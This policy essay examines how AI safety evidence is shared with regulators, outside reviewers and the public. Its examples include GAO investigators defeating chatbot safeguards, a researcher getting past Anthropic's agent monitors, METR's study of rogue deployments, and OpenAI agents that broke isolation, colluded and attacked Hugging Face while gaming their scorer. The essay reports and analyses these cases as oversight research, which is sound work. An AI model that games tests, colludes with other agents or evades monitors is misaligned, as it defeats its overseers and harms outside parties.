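The researchers published their results in May 2014. Without Volkswagen's software, they could not show why its cars polluted so much. California's air regulator and the EPA asked the company, which blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

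Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. That September, the EU began requiring road tests for new car models in addition to laboratory tests.

The Volkswagen case is the closest to testing a released AI model. The researchers needed only the cars and a different test from the regulator's, not confidential documents. AI models may also recognise a test, so outsiders who write their own could catch something that an agency's standard test would miss. However, some AI models are never released outside the company, so outsiders can't get hold of them as easily as they could rent a Volkswagen.

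The outsiders also needed the regulators, because only an agency could refuse to approve the next year's cars. Without that threat, the company might have kept blaming technical problems.

### How much do extra readers help?

Even careful officials can miss flaws when they have a lot of evidence to read. For the EU's review of chlorpyrifos, the maker submitted 100 unpublished studies, which Mie and colleagues estimated at tens of thousands of pages. Extra readers help because each may notice something the others overlooked. A simple calculation illustrates how much, using made-up figures because nobody has measured the real ones.

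Suppose an agency catches 60% of the flaws in a company's safety evidence. Then 20 outside readers study the same evidence, and each catches only 5% of the flaws. If they all work independently:

- Chance that one reader misses a given flaw: 0.95
- Chance that all 20 miss it: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
- Chance that the agency misses it too: 0.40 × 0.36 ≈ 0.14

Together, the agency and the readers miss about 14% of the flaws, compared with 40% for the agency alone. Each reader is one-twelfth as likely as the agency to catch a flaw, but as a group they catch nearly two-thirds of the flaws it misses.

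If only half of all flaws are visible in the public documents, outside readers can't help with the rest, and the agency still misses 40% of those. The overall share missed is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 14%, or about 27%, so the readers provide half the benefit they would if every flaw were visible.

The assumption that everyone works independently is generous. Some flaws are easy to spot and others are hard, so readers tend to find the same ones as the agency and as each other. Suppose half the flaws are easy, and the agency catches 90% of them and each reader 9%. For the hard half, the agency catches 30% and each reader 1%. The averages are still 60% and 5%, but the group now misses much more:

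- Easy flaws: 0.10 × 0.91²⁰ ≈ 1.5% missed
- Hard flaws: 0.70 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 57% missed
- All flaws: about 29% missed

If half the flaws of each kind are also hidden from the 20 readers, the share missed rises to about 35%, only five percentage points less than when the agency reviews alone.

| Who examines the evidence | Share of flaws missed |
|---|---|
| Agency alone | 40% |
| Agency and 20 independent readers | 14% |
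| The same, with half the flaws hidden from readers | 27% |
| Agency and 20 readers who struggle with the same hard flaws | 29% |
| The same, with half the flaws hidden from readers | 35% |
| Agency, 20 readers who struggle with the same hard flaws, and one specialist; nothing hidden | 21% |

The last row adds one reader with an unusual method, who catches 30% of the hard flaws, including those that everyone else tends to miss. Adding this reader reduces the share missed from 29% to 21%, almost as much as the 20 ordinary readers did together. The West Virginia researchers also had an unusual method, because they drove the cars while the agency tested them in a laboratory. Publishing evidence is partly a way to find such people, since an agency often can't tell in advance who they are.

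More readers also raise more mistaken objections. Suppose a report has ten flaws, and the agency finds six alone but about 8.6 with the help of 20 independent readers. If each reader also raises one mistaken objection, officials must examine 20 false alarms to find about 2.6 more flaws, or about eight false alarms per added flaw. If the readers have trouble finding the same flaws as the agency, they add only about one, which means about 19 false alarms per added flaw.

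Checking 20 objections at two days each would take one official about two months. That would be worthwhile if it revealed that a test had missed a dangerous ability, but hard to justify if it only corrected a mislabelled chart. It would also burden a small body such as the US government's AI testing centre. False alarms can harm the public directly too, for instance if patients stop taking a drug that helps them.

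The agency does not have to check every objection alone. When the evidence and the criticism are both public, companies and other researchers can answer weak objections, as scientists from Dow and the laboratory tried to do with the chlorpyrifos reanalysis. The agency can also give priority to objections that several readers raised independently, and it can ask critics to show their calculations, which they can do only if they have the numbers.

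### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug and pesticide reviewers have fairly settled methods. A Cochrane reviewer knows what a clinical study report should contain, so they can notice a missing section, and researchers broadly agree on how to count heart attacks. AI testers still disagree about which tests to run, how hard to push a model and what a high score means. Outsiders therefore have more trouble telling an error from a reasonable choice, and will probably raise more false alarms. But the regulator has the same difficulty, so it probably misses more errors than it would with a drug, and it has more to gain from outsiders who try different methods.

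AI models also change much faster than pesticides or drugs. Mie and colleagues published their reanalysis 20 years after the chlorpyrifos study, and Nissen and Wolski published their analysis eight years after the FDA approved rosiglitazone, but both products were still on sale. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so outsiders would need the evidence at or soon after release. Later findings can still help, because developers often use the same tests on successive models, and finding a flaw in a test can improve the next result. Repeating an AI test can also be much quicker than repeating a drug trial, for anyone who has the model.

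*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI development with nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. It argues that developers should document their safety decisions in far more detail, partly because aviation's strict documentation rules have not stifled innovation. It also cites research that used safety methods from aviation and medical devices to uncover hazards in AI systems, but found that developers had to keep monitoring the systems after release. Outsiders would also have to keep checking a model as its developer updates it, whereas the chemical in a pesticide stays the same.

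The biggest difference is that AI safety evidence can itself be dangerous. The raw data in the chlorpyrifos study were measurements of rats' brains, and clinical reports mostly need protection for patients' privacy and trade secrets. Nobody could use either to hurt large numbers of people. A transcript in which an AI model without safeguards explains how to make a virus could be used that way, and each additional reader might leak it as well as find a flaw in it. If an agency showed such a transcript to 20 readers, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

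## Which safety evidence has good reason to stay confidential?

A transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus should stay confidential, and few people who want more openness would disagree. The dispute is over how much else a company or agency may withhold along with it. One test produces a result (the score or finding), a method (how the testers got it), raw data (questions, prompts and transcripts) and usually a decision, such as releasing the model or restricting access to it. A good reason for withholding the transcript may not justify withholding the score.

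Developers and governments mainly give six reasons for keeping safety evidence confidential. The table shows the evidence for which each reason is strongest, though some entries are open to dispute.

| Reason | Result | Method | Raw data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological or cyber detail | Rarely, for example while a software flaw remains unrepaired | Only steps that would work as instructions | Yes, where it contains the detail | No |
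| Weakening safeguards | No | The techniques that worked | The prompts that worked | No |
| Test questions losing their value | No | No | Questions and answers, while the test is in use | No |
| Trade secrets | Sometimes, before release | Some details of training and elicitation | Some | No |
| Candour and fear of liability | No | No | Staff opinions and first reports of incidents | The discussion, but not the decision |
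| Classified sources | Sometimes | Often | Often | Rarely |

### Dangerous details and working attacks

Instructions for dangerous biological procedures have the clearest reason to stay confidential. Nobody can take them back once they are published, they stay dangerous for decades, and a single reader could use them to do great harm. But these reasons justify withholding little beyond the instructions themselves. Knowing that a model answered 62% of the questions about a dangerous procedure doesn't help anyone carry it out.

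Software flaws are different because companies can repair them. Until the owner fixes a flaw and users install the fix, there is good reason to keep even its existence secret. After that, the case for secrecy is weak.

Prompts that defeat one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models. This is a reason to keep the prompts from the public and to share them with other developers, who might not otherwise know that their models have the same weakness.

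### Test questions that models could memorise

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale holds the questions back because models learn tests that circulate widely, according to Max Fenkell, its head of policy, in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He said a trustworthy test therefore needs questions that no model has seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a platform in July that also grades models on exclusive data.

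A leak of the DualChem questions could make an average model look almost as capable as the best one. Models generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. A typical model that had memorised the answers to 30% of the 600 questions would get those 180 right and half of the other 420, for a total of 390, or 65%.

In a test of dangerous ability, that mistake makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer has little reason to cause it on purpose. But DualChem also measures how models handle questions they should perhaps refuse. A developer that had the 600 questions could train its model to refuse those and little else, which would make the model look safer than it is.

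These reasons for confidentiality don't apply to the format, the scoring rules or the scores, and Scale released overall figures. It tested about 30 models and found they usually answered a question even when they recognised it could have harmful uses. They were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk as high and the benefit as low.

Outsiders can't tell how often answering was a failure. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question like how to synthesise a protein, which most people would ask for good reasons. If many of the 600 questions resemble that one, answering was often correct.

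Publishing a few questions would help to settle this and would barely affect scores. If Scale published 20 of the 600 and every model memorised them, a typical model's score would rise from 50% to 51.7%, or 310 out of 600. That gain is smaller than the margin of error on a 600-question test, about 4 points either way. Scale could also publish 20 extra questions of the same kind and leave them out of the score.

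Test-makers have other defences against memorised answers, but each has a drawback. Scale AI's *SciPredict* takes its questions from scientific papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025, so models trained on earlier text are unlikely to know the results. That protection weakens as developers train new models on newer text. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a benchmark of 99 problems from published research. Outsiders can look up the sources, but OpenAI could not rule out that the models had already seen them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, a Chinese news report.

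### Trade secrets

A rival could save a lot of money by copying a developer's training methods from a detailed report. In 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what that exception might cover before a company starts training a model.

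Rivals could use the planned dates to predict a release, and the amount of computing power to estimate costs. But the dates would also help safety testers, schools and job centres prepare, so Belfield wanted to weigh each item separately instead of exempting a whole category. For security, he suggested that a company tell the public whether its protections meet its own commitments, and give governments the details. The public would get only the conclusion, which is probably as much as it can safely know about defences against theft.

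Companies often keep their training data secret too. Belfield noted an allegation that being open about the data could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. If that is part of the motive, companies claim trade secrecy partly because they fear liability.

US freedom-of-information law does not weigh the public benefit in this way. *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* (Spivack, 2026) explains that, until 2019, the government had to show that releasing a company's commercial information would cause it substantial competitive harm in order to withhold it. The Supreme Court then dropped that requirement. Now the government can generally withhold the information if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An agency may therefore be able to withhold a test result even if releasing it would not harm the developer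 commercially.

Confidentiality is hardest to judge when the trade secret is also the evidence of risk. A person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Elicitation, such as extra training to bring out a model's full ability, is a likely example. Rivals might learn from the details of that training, but critics need them to judge whether a low score means anything. A developer could still publish how many hours its testers spent, what tools the model had, and how much the extra training raised the score.

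### Candour, liability and classified sources

Regulators need companies to tell them things that reflect badly on the company. An engineer may write that a test was rushed and that she doesn't trust the result. If the company has to publish that comment, its lawyers will probably delete it, and then regulators won't see it either. Companies have some reason to worry about publishing, since PauseAI went to the Australian police over a rating that OpenAI itself had published.

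The same reason applies to a company's first report of an incident, which European rules may require within two days, while the company is still guessing at the cause. The reason is much weaker for the final report, because by then the company should know what happened, and it doesn't apply to test scores at all.

Lawmakers can also deal with the fear of lawsuits directly. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of an accident, but lawyers cannot use them as evidence in a suit for damages.

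Protecting classified sources can justify more secrecy than any other reason. A government's cyber test may include software flaws that an intelligence agency has found but not disclosed, or techniques it has watched foreign hackers use. Publishing detailed scores could hint at them, even if the test itself stayed secret. This reason justifies secrecy for the classified US benchmark much better than for the framework around it. De Mooy (2026) argued in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

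### Would developers test less if they had to publish?

Even a sensible duty to publish could backfire, because a company that has to publish every test of dangerous ability can avoid bad news by running fewer tests. It can also write more vaguely, as other companies could learn to do from the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI.

However, companies may withhold evidence from regulators even when their filings are confidential. GSK failed to give the FDA certain safety data on rosiglitazone, and pesticide companies left studies out of their EU applications, even though the public could not freely read the files in either case.

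Publicity can also lead to more testing. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, secretly tested whether four chatbots would help plan attacks. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that it generally refused more often. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported the rerun and noted that nobody had independently verified the result. But OpenAI was responding to the GAO's findings, so the episode is weak evidence of how many tests it would run if it had to publish all of its own results.

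These cases are only indirect evidence. Comparing the number of tests in system cards before and after January 2026, when California's publication requirement took effect, would be more informative, although companies may have changed their testing for other reasons.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk by requiring the tests as well as the reports, as the EU's AI Act does for the most capable models. They can also prescribe what a report contains, such as how many questions the developer asked the model, how often it refused, and what score would have changed the developer's decision. Developers would find it harder to be vague about these details than about biological risk in general.

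### Public thresholds with secret tests

US export controls have combined openness and secrecy for decades. De Mooy gives the example of encryption, where the government published thresholds in bits (a measure of key length) so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes that the government publish the AI abilities that trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

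If the standard for review were public, outsiders could notice when a model that seemed to qualify had not been reviewed, and developers could cite the standard to dispute a ruling, but neither group could tell whether the secret test was any good.

The comparison is imperfect, because a company knows the length of an encryption key but has to test a model to learn how well it attacks computer systems. The nearest equivalent to key length is the amount of computation used in training, for which past rules and proposals have set thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy pointed out that developers can stay just below a threshold, that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, and that later fine-tuning can change what a model can do without crossing it. She would use a threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities.

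### Government reports that leave out the recipes

An agency can also test products itself and publish what it finds. US road-safety officials do this with crash tests, as the Associated Press noted in its report on CAISSI's silence. The GAO released the results of its AI chatbot tests on November 18, 2026.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to look into how people could misuse commercial AI. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Safeguards activated on all four, but once the investigators had got past them, all four gave useful information in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* labels the chatbots "Platform A" to "Platform D" and omits their names, the prompts, and the methods the investigators used to defeat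 the safeguards.

Outsiders still had enough information to criticise the test's design. Anthropic objected that the GAO had not measured uplift because it had not compared the chatbots with what a person could find without them. The company also said that the platforms had faced different scenarios, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the platforms. Readers of the public report therefore know how much weight to give it without having to rely on the agency's word, as they would have with a confidential version.

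Nobody outside the GAO could repeat the tests, however. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that even Anthropic asked for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results" and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Keeping the prompts from the public was reasonable, but it is harder to see why a developer should not get every prompt that defeated its own model. Hiding the platforms' names also prevents customers from knowing whether a company has fixed the problem the GAO found in its product.

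### Redaction, delay and anonymity

Under a narrow redaction rule, a company starts with the whole document and removes only what falls under a listed reason for confidentiality. The European Medicines Agency has shown that this can work for drug trials, though AI reports would need more redactions because the evidence is more dangerous. Outsiders could recalculate the results, criticise the method and see where text was removed. They would need a reviewer who had seen the full text to tell them whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

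The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that companies publish redacted safety cases, which explain why a model will not cause a catastrophe, for internal models as well as released ones. Scientists could then comment on the safety cases, and no regulator would have to approve them. A policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher wrote the paper together after disagreeing about an earlier California bill. Of the partial measures, this would most help research on models that outsiders can't test.

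Some evidence needs to stay confidential only for a time and can be published later. In a drug-discovery contest this year, the organisers held back measurements for 750 compounds until the contest closed, and more than 270 participants had to predict them, according to Inductive (2026), the company that won. Test-makers could likewise publish their questions when they retire a test, and agencies could describe a software flaw after it is fixed. Delayed release can allow almost every check, including replication if the model is still available, but the checks come late, perhaps after the developer has replaced the model. Delay doesn't help with instructions for making a virus, which never become safe to publish.

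A Foundation for American Innovation paper suggested that a government institute announce when a developer first reaches a major new capability, without naming the developer or explaining how it got there. Withholding the name would protect the company instead of the evidence. The public would get a warning but could not hold anyone to account. With so few frontier developers, rivals and journalists would probably guess the name within days.

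De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These would show whether a review ever leads to a restriction. If officials cleared 40 models out of 40, each within a day, Congress would have good reason to ask what the review involved. But the figures could not show whether any particular decision was right. The yearly totals of safety incidents that California will publish have the same limit.

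### Who would see what in one biological-risk test

Imagine that a developer tests a new model, with its safeguards switched off, on 200 private questions about planning a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer decided beforehand to tighten security if the model scored at least 70%. The model gets 124 questions right, or 62%, and the developer releases it without the extra security.

The table divides the evidence among the public, vetted researchers (people a public authority has approved to see non-public data under set conditions) and the agency.

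| Evidence | Public | Vetted researcher | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% threshold and the date the developer set it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score, number of questions, number of refusals, human experts' score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring rule and elicitation | Outline, with hours and tools | Full, under a duty not to share trade secrets | Full |
| Test questions | Three, with the dangerous parts removed | All, in a secure room | All |
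| Transcripts | None | All, in a secure room | All |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Success rate only | Those relevant to the review | All |
| Intelligence about who might attempt the procedure | None | None | Yes |
| The decision and the reasons for it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The public can learn a lot from the second row alone. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 69%, just below the threshold. But if the model refused 14 questions and the developer marked them as wrong, the score may understate what the model knows. Without those questions, it got 124 out of 186, or about 67%, with an interval of about 60% to 73%, so it may have crossed the threshold. Publishing the number of refusals would reveal nothing dangerous, and outsiders need it to do this calculation.

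A vetted researcher could also read the answers. If the answer key was wrong on eight questions the model had answered correctly, the score would rise to 132 out of 186, or 71%. The public could not have found that mistake, but the researcher could publish the corrected score without quoting any of the questions, and journalists could then ask the developer why it had not tightened security.

Sharing the evidence with fewer researchers also reduces the risk of a leak. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three researchers and 18% with 20.

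The agency's extra information matters mostly for its decision. If the agency knew that a terrorist group was trying to carry out this procedure, it might want stricter security even at a score of 62%. It could announce the score and its request for stricter security without mentioning the group.

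## What can reviewers admitted by the developer find and report?

A developer can show outsiders evidence that it won't publish. It chooses an organisation, which signs a nondisclosure agreement, examines the material and publishes a judgement. Anthropic defended this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), citing two of the usual reasons for confidentiality, commercial secrets and the risk of misuse.

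In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed evidence from several companies on terms like these. Its reports describe how much it could see and how much control the companies had over what it published, so readers can judge the arrangement as well as the findings.

### METR's review of a survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' work without them could greatly speed up AI development or dangerous work in other fields. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for those fields and argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied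 mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out in May, concluded that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was too weak to support the claim that the risk was very low. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model had reached the threshold. But a 40% chance would not support the claim that the risk was very low.

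Five of the 16 had at first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and afterwards explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five, whom it had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

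Correcting that mistake only changes the count from 16 negative answers to 15. The follow-up itself is probably a bigger weakness, because Anthropic went back only to the five employees, almost a third of the total, whose first answers had implied more risk. Some of the other 11 might have misread the question in the opposite direction, but the company did not check. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

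The survey's wording may also have led employees to give lower answers. They could see from the title that it concerned a higher safety level for AI research, and the key table described abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR had another reason to doubt the answers: its own trials had shown that software developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument from the survey didn't cover a model that could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating the work. Such a model might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic also didn't explain why AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous biology.

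Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. When a developer assesses a later model before release, or a model it will never release, it will not have months of public use to draw on, and the survey, or something like it, might be the best evidence available.

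Outsiders could have found some of these weaknesses by themselves:

| Weakness | Where METR found it | Could the public have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| One employee never directly answered the key question | Correspondence with Anthropic | No |
| The lowest answer covered any chance below 50% | The survey questions, which Anthropic shared privately | No |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low answers | The survey questions | No |
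| Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers implied more risk | The public system card, with private summaries of the follow-up | Yes, but not the details |
| Research could speed up dangerously without full automation | The public Risk Report | Yes |
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research would be automated first | The public Risk Report | Yes |

A critic with only the public documents could have challenged the logic but would have had to take the survey largely on trust, whereas METR could show exactly what was wrong with the survey.

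### Why METR published two versions of the review

METR began its official review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25. On April 27, it sent two finished versions of the review. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, so it left out two complaints, one about the missing answer and one about the word "modest". The Risk Report had dropped that word when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which slightly overstated what the survey had shown.

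The updated version of METR's review reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, apart from a footnote explaining the assumption. If METR had published only that version, most readers would not have realised that Anthropic had miscounted its main piece of evidence. METR published both versions and recommended the original. It also promised another if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion.

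The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication, but it did neither. It had also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto and allow only redactions.

### The Frontier Risk Report: four companies at once

METR had more freedom in a joint review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it also published in May, as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the period from February 16 to March 16. Few outsiders had examined models that companies were using only internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

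METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

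The companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their unpublished information it could use. METR then wrote the public version, sent them a draft a week before publication, and made only minor edits in response.

METR acknowledged that a company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved any of its information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

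METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It objected to redactions only for fairly strong reasons, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Each of these choices could be reasonable on its own, but together they make the report much less useful for finding out which company has the worst safeguards, which is probably what a journalist or a customer would want to know first.

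### What a redaction statement covers

In a redaction statement, a reviewer tells readers who cannot see the withheld material whether it matters to the reviewer's conclusions. The Frontier Risk Report opens with one, in which METR wrote that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says otherwise.

METR said that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It had not flagged these because they weren't highly relevant to the risk, which it called a subjective judgement. METR was judging whether agents could run out of control, and a detail that made no difference to that question might still matter a great deal to a researcher comparing monitoring systems.

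A redaction statement also does not cover evidence that a company never included. In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria. But the section on automated research had no redactions. Anthropic had summarised the survey and its internal monitoring without publishing either, and METR did not assess whether it was right to withhold them.

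### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessment is a review in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A model might do harm inside the company long before that, and the danger also depends on how the company monitors it. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because the attack happened during development and testing the finished product could not have caught it.

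METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that watches the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One depended on a detail of the company's internal software that an outsider would have been very unlikely to guess.

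A weakness that a skilled person can exploit isn't necessarily one that a model can. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that a METR researcher, playing a misbehaving model, got past the monitors with modest effort. METR judged that this would be very hard for current models, because Anthropic could also have monitored the planning that the researcher did beforehand. The report gives readers a useful estimate of the danger without instructions for exploiting the weakness, which is roughly what a good public summary should do.

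The second embedded assessment took place at OpenAI, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days there between July 29 and August 16. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the automated scorer would judge them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly.

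The extra visits gave the reviewers much more evidence. At first, they had about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained in a draft that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied many more, and they ended up with about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. To check whether important agents were still missing, they tried to trace 100 random messages to records in their set. They estimated that well over 95% of the relevant messages came from agents in the set. If they had accepted the first batch, their report would have depended on OpenAI's choice of what to show them.

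The review had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates and questions. The reviewers could not use the internal model that about 95% of the agents ran on, and they had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The records were so long that the reviewers had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that most of the other agents ran on, for much of the reading. They found errors in its work and said that they could not rule out deception. OpenAI also let them publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100.

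OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside review. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and were not asked to check it. They described what the agents did, but did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the attack or whether its planned repairs would work, so readers have only the company's account of its planned response.

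METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR admitted that its reviewers were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. The reviewers stood by their substantive conclusions.

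| Review in 2026 | Reviewers and time | What they could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Risk Report, one section | Small METR team, about seven weeks | Survey questions and other unpublished evidence | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR, covering one month at four companies | Internal models and unpublished information | Could redact, or leave silently early on; no veto over the report |
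| Anthropic's monitoring of agents | One person, three weeks on site | Part of the live monitoring system | The public account leaves out sensitive details |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 records and interviews with staff; not the main model | Could redact any unpublished information except the basic terms |
| Anthropic from October | Six METR researchers, continuing | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Can redact narrow categories; no veto |

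### How the terms changed in the autumn

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic began in October with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.

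These terms fix two of the main problems with the earlier reviews, the veto and the broad right to redact, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic has created three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the company had not kept its chief executive's promise, because it was giving them access for particular investigations rather than the access an employee has. He hoped the company would treat the agreements as a step towards the original promise. OpenAI said the programme met its commitments under the White House accord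 on AI safety, which is a separate and weaker promise.

### Who should choose and pay the reviewers?

At present, the developer decides on outside review. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the developer's control. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, would let the developer choose whom to invite but settle the evaluators' rights beforehand. Evaluators would get anything they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. They would stay continuously, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants, although those inspectors have a legal right to be there and an evaluator at Anthropic is there only by invitation.

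*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating the reviewers. An accreditation programme would decide who was qualified, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. This last body is modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss a similar idea, in which a public or standalone body licenses organisations to verify AI systems. They are more sceptical of embedding because they think evaluators who work inside a company on its terms may come to serve the developer's needs more than anyone else's. Licensing does not remove that risk if the company can still choose among the licensed organisations,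 but a body that can revoke licences gives evaluators a reason to satisfy someone besides the developer.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* goes furthest towards admitting critics. It would allow several groups, chosen to represent a range of views, to review a mostly unredacted risk report. A group might qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or getting a government to appoint it. It would also have to show that it could keep secrets and had no financial conflict of interest. A campaign group such as the Midas Project could in principle qualify, though security requirements would probably keep out many small organisations.

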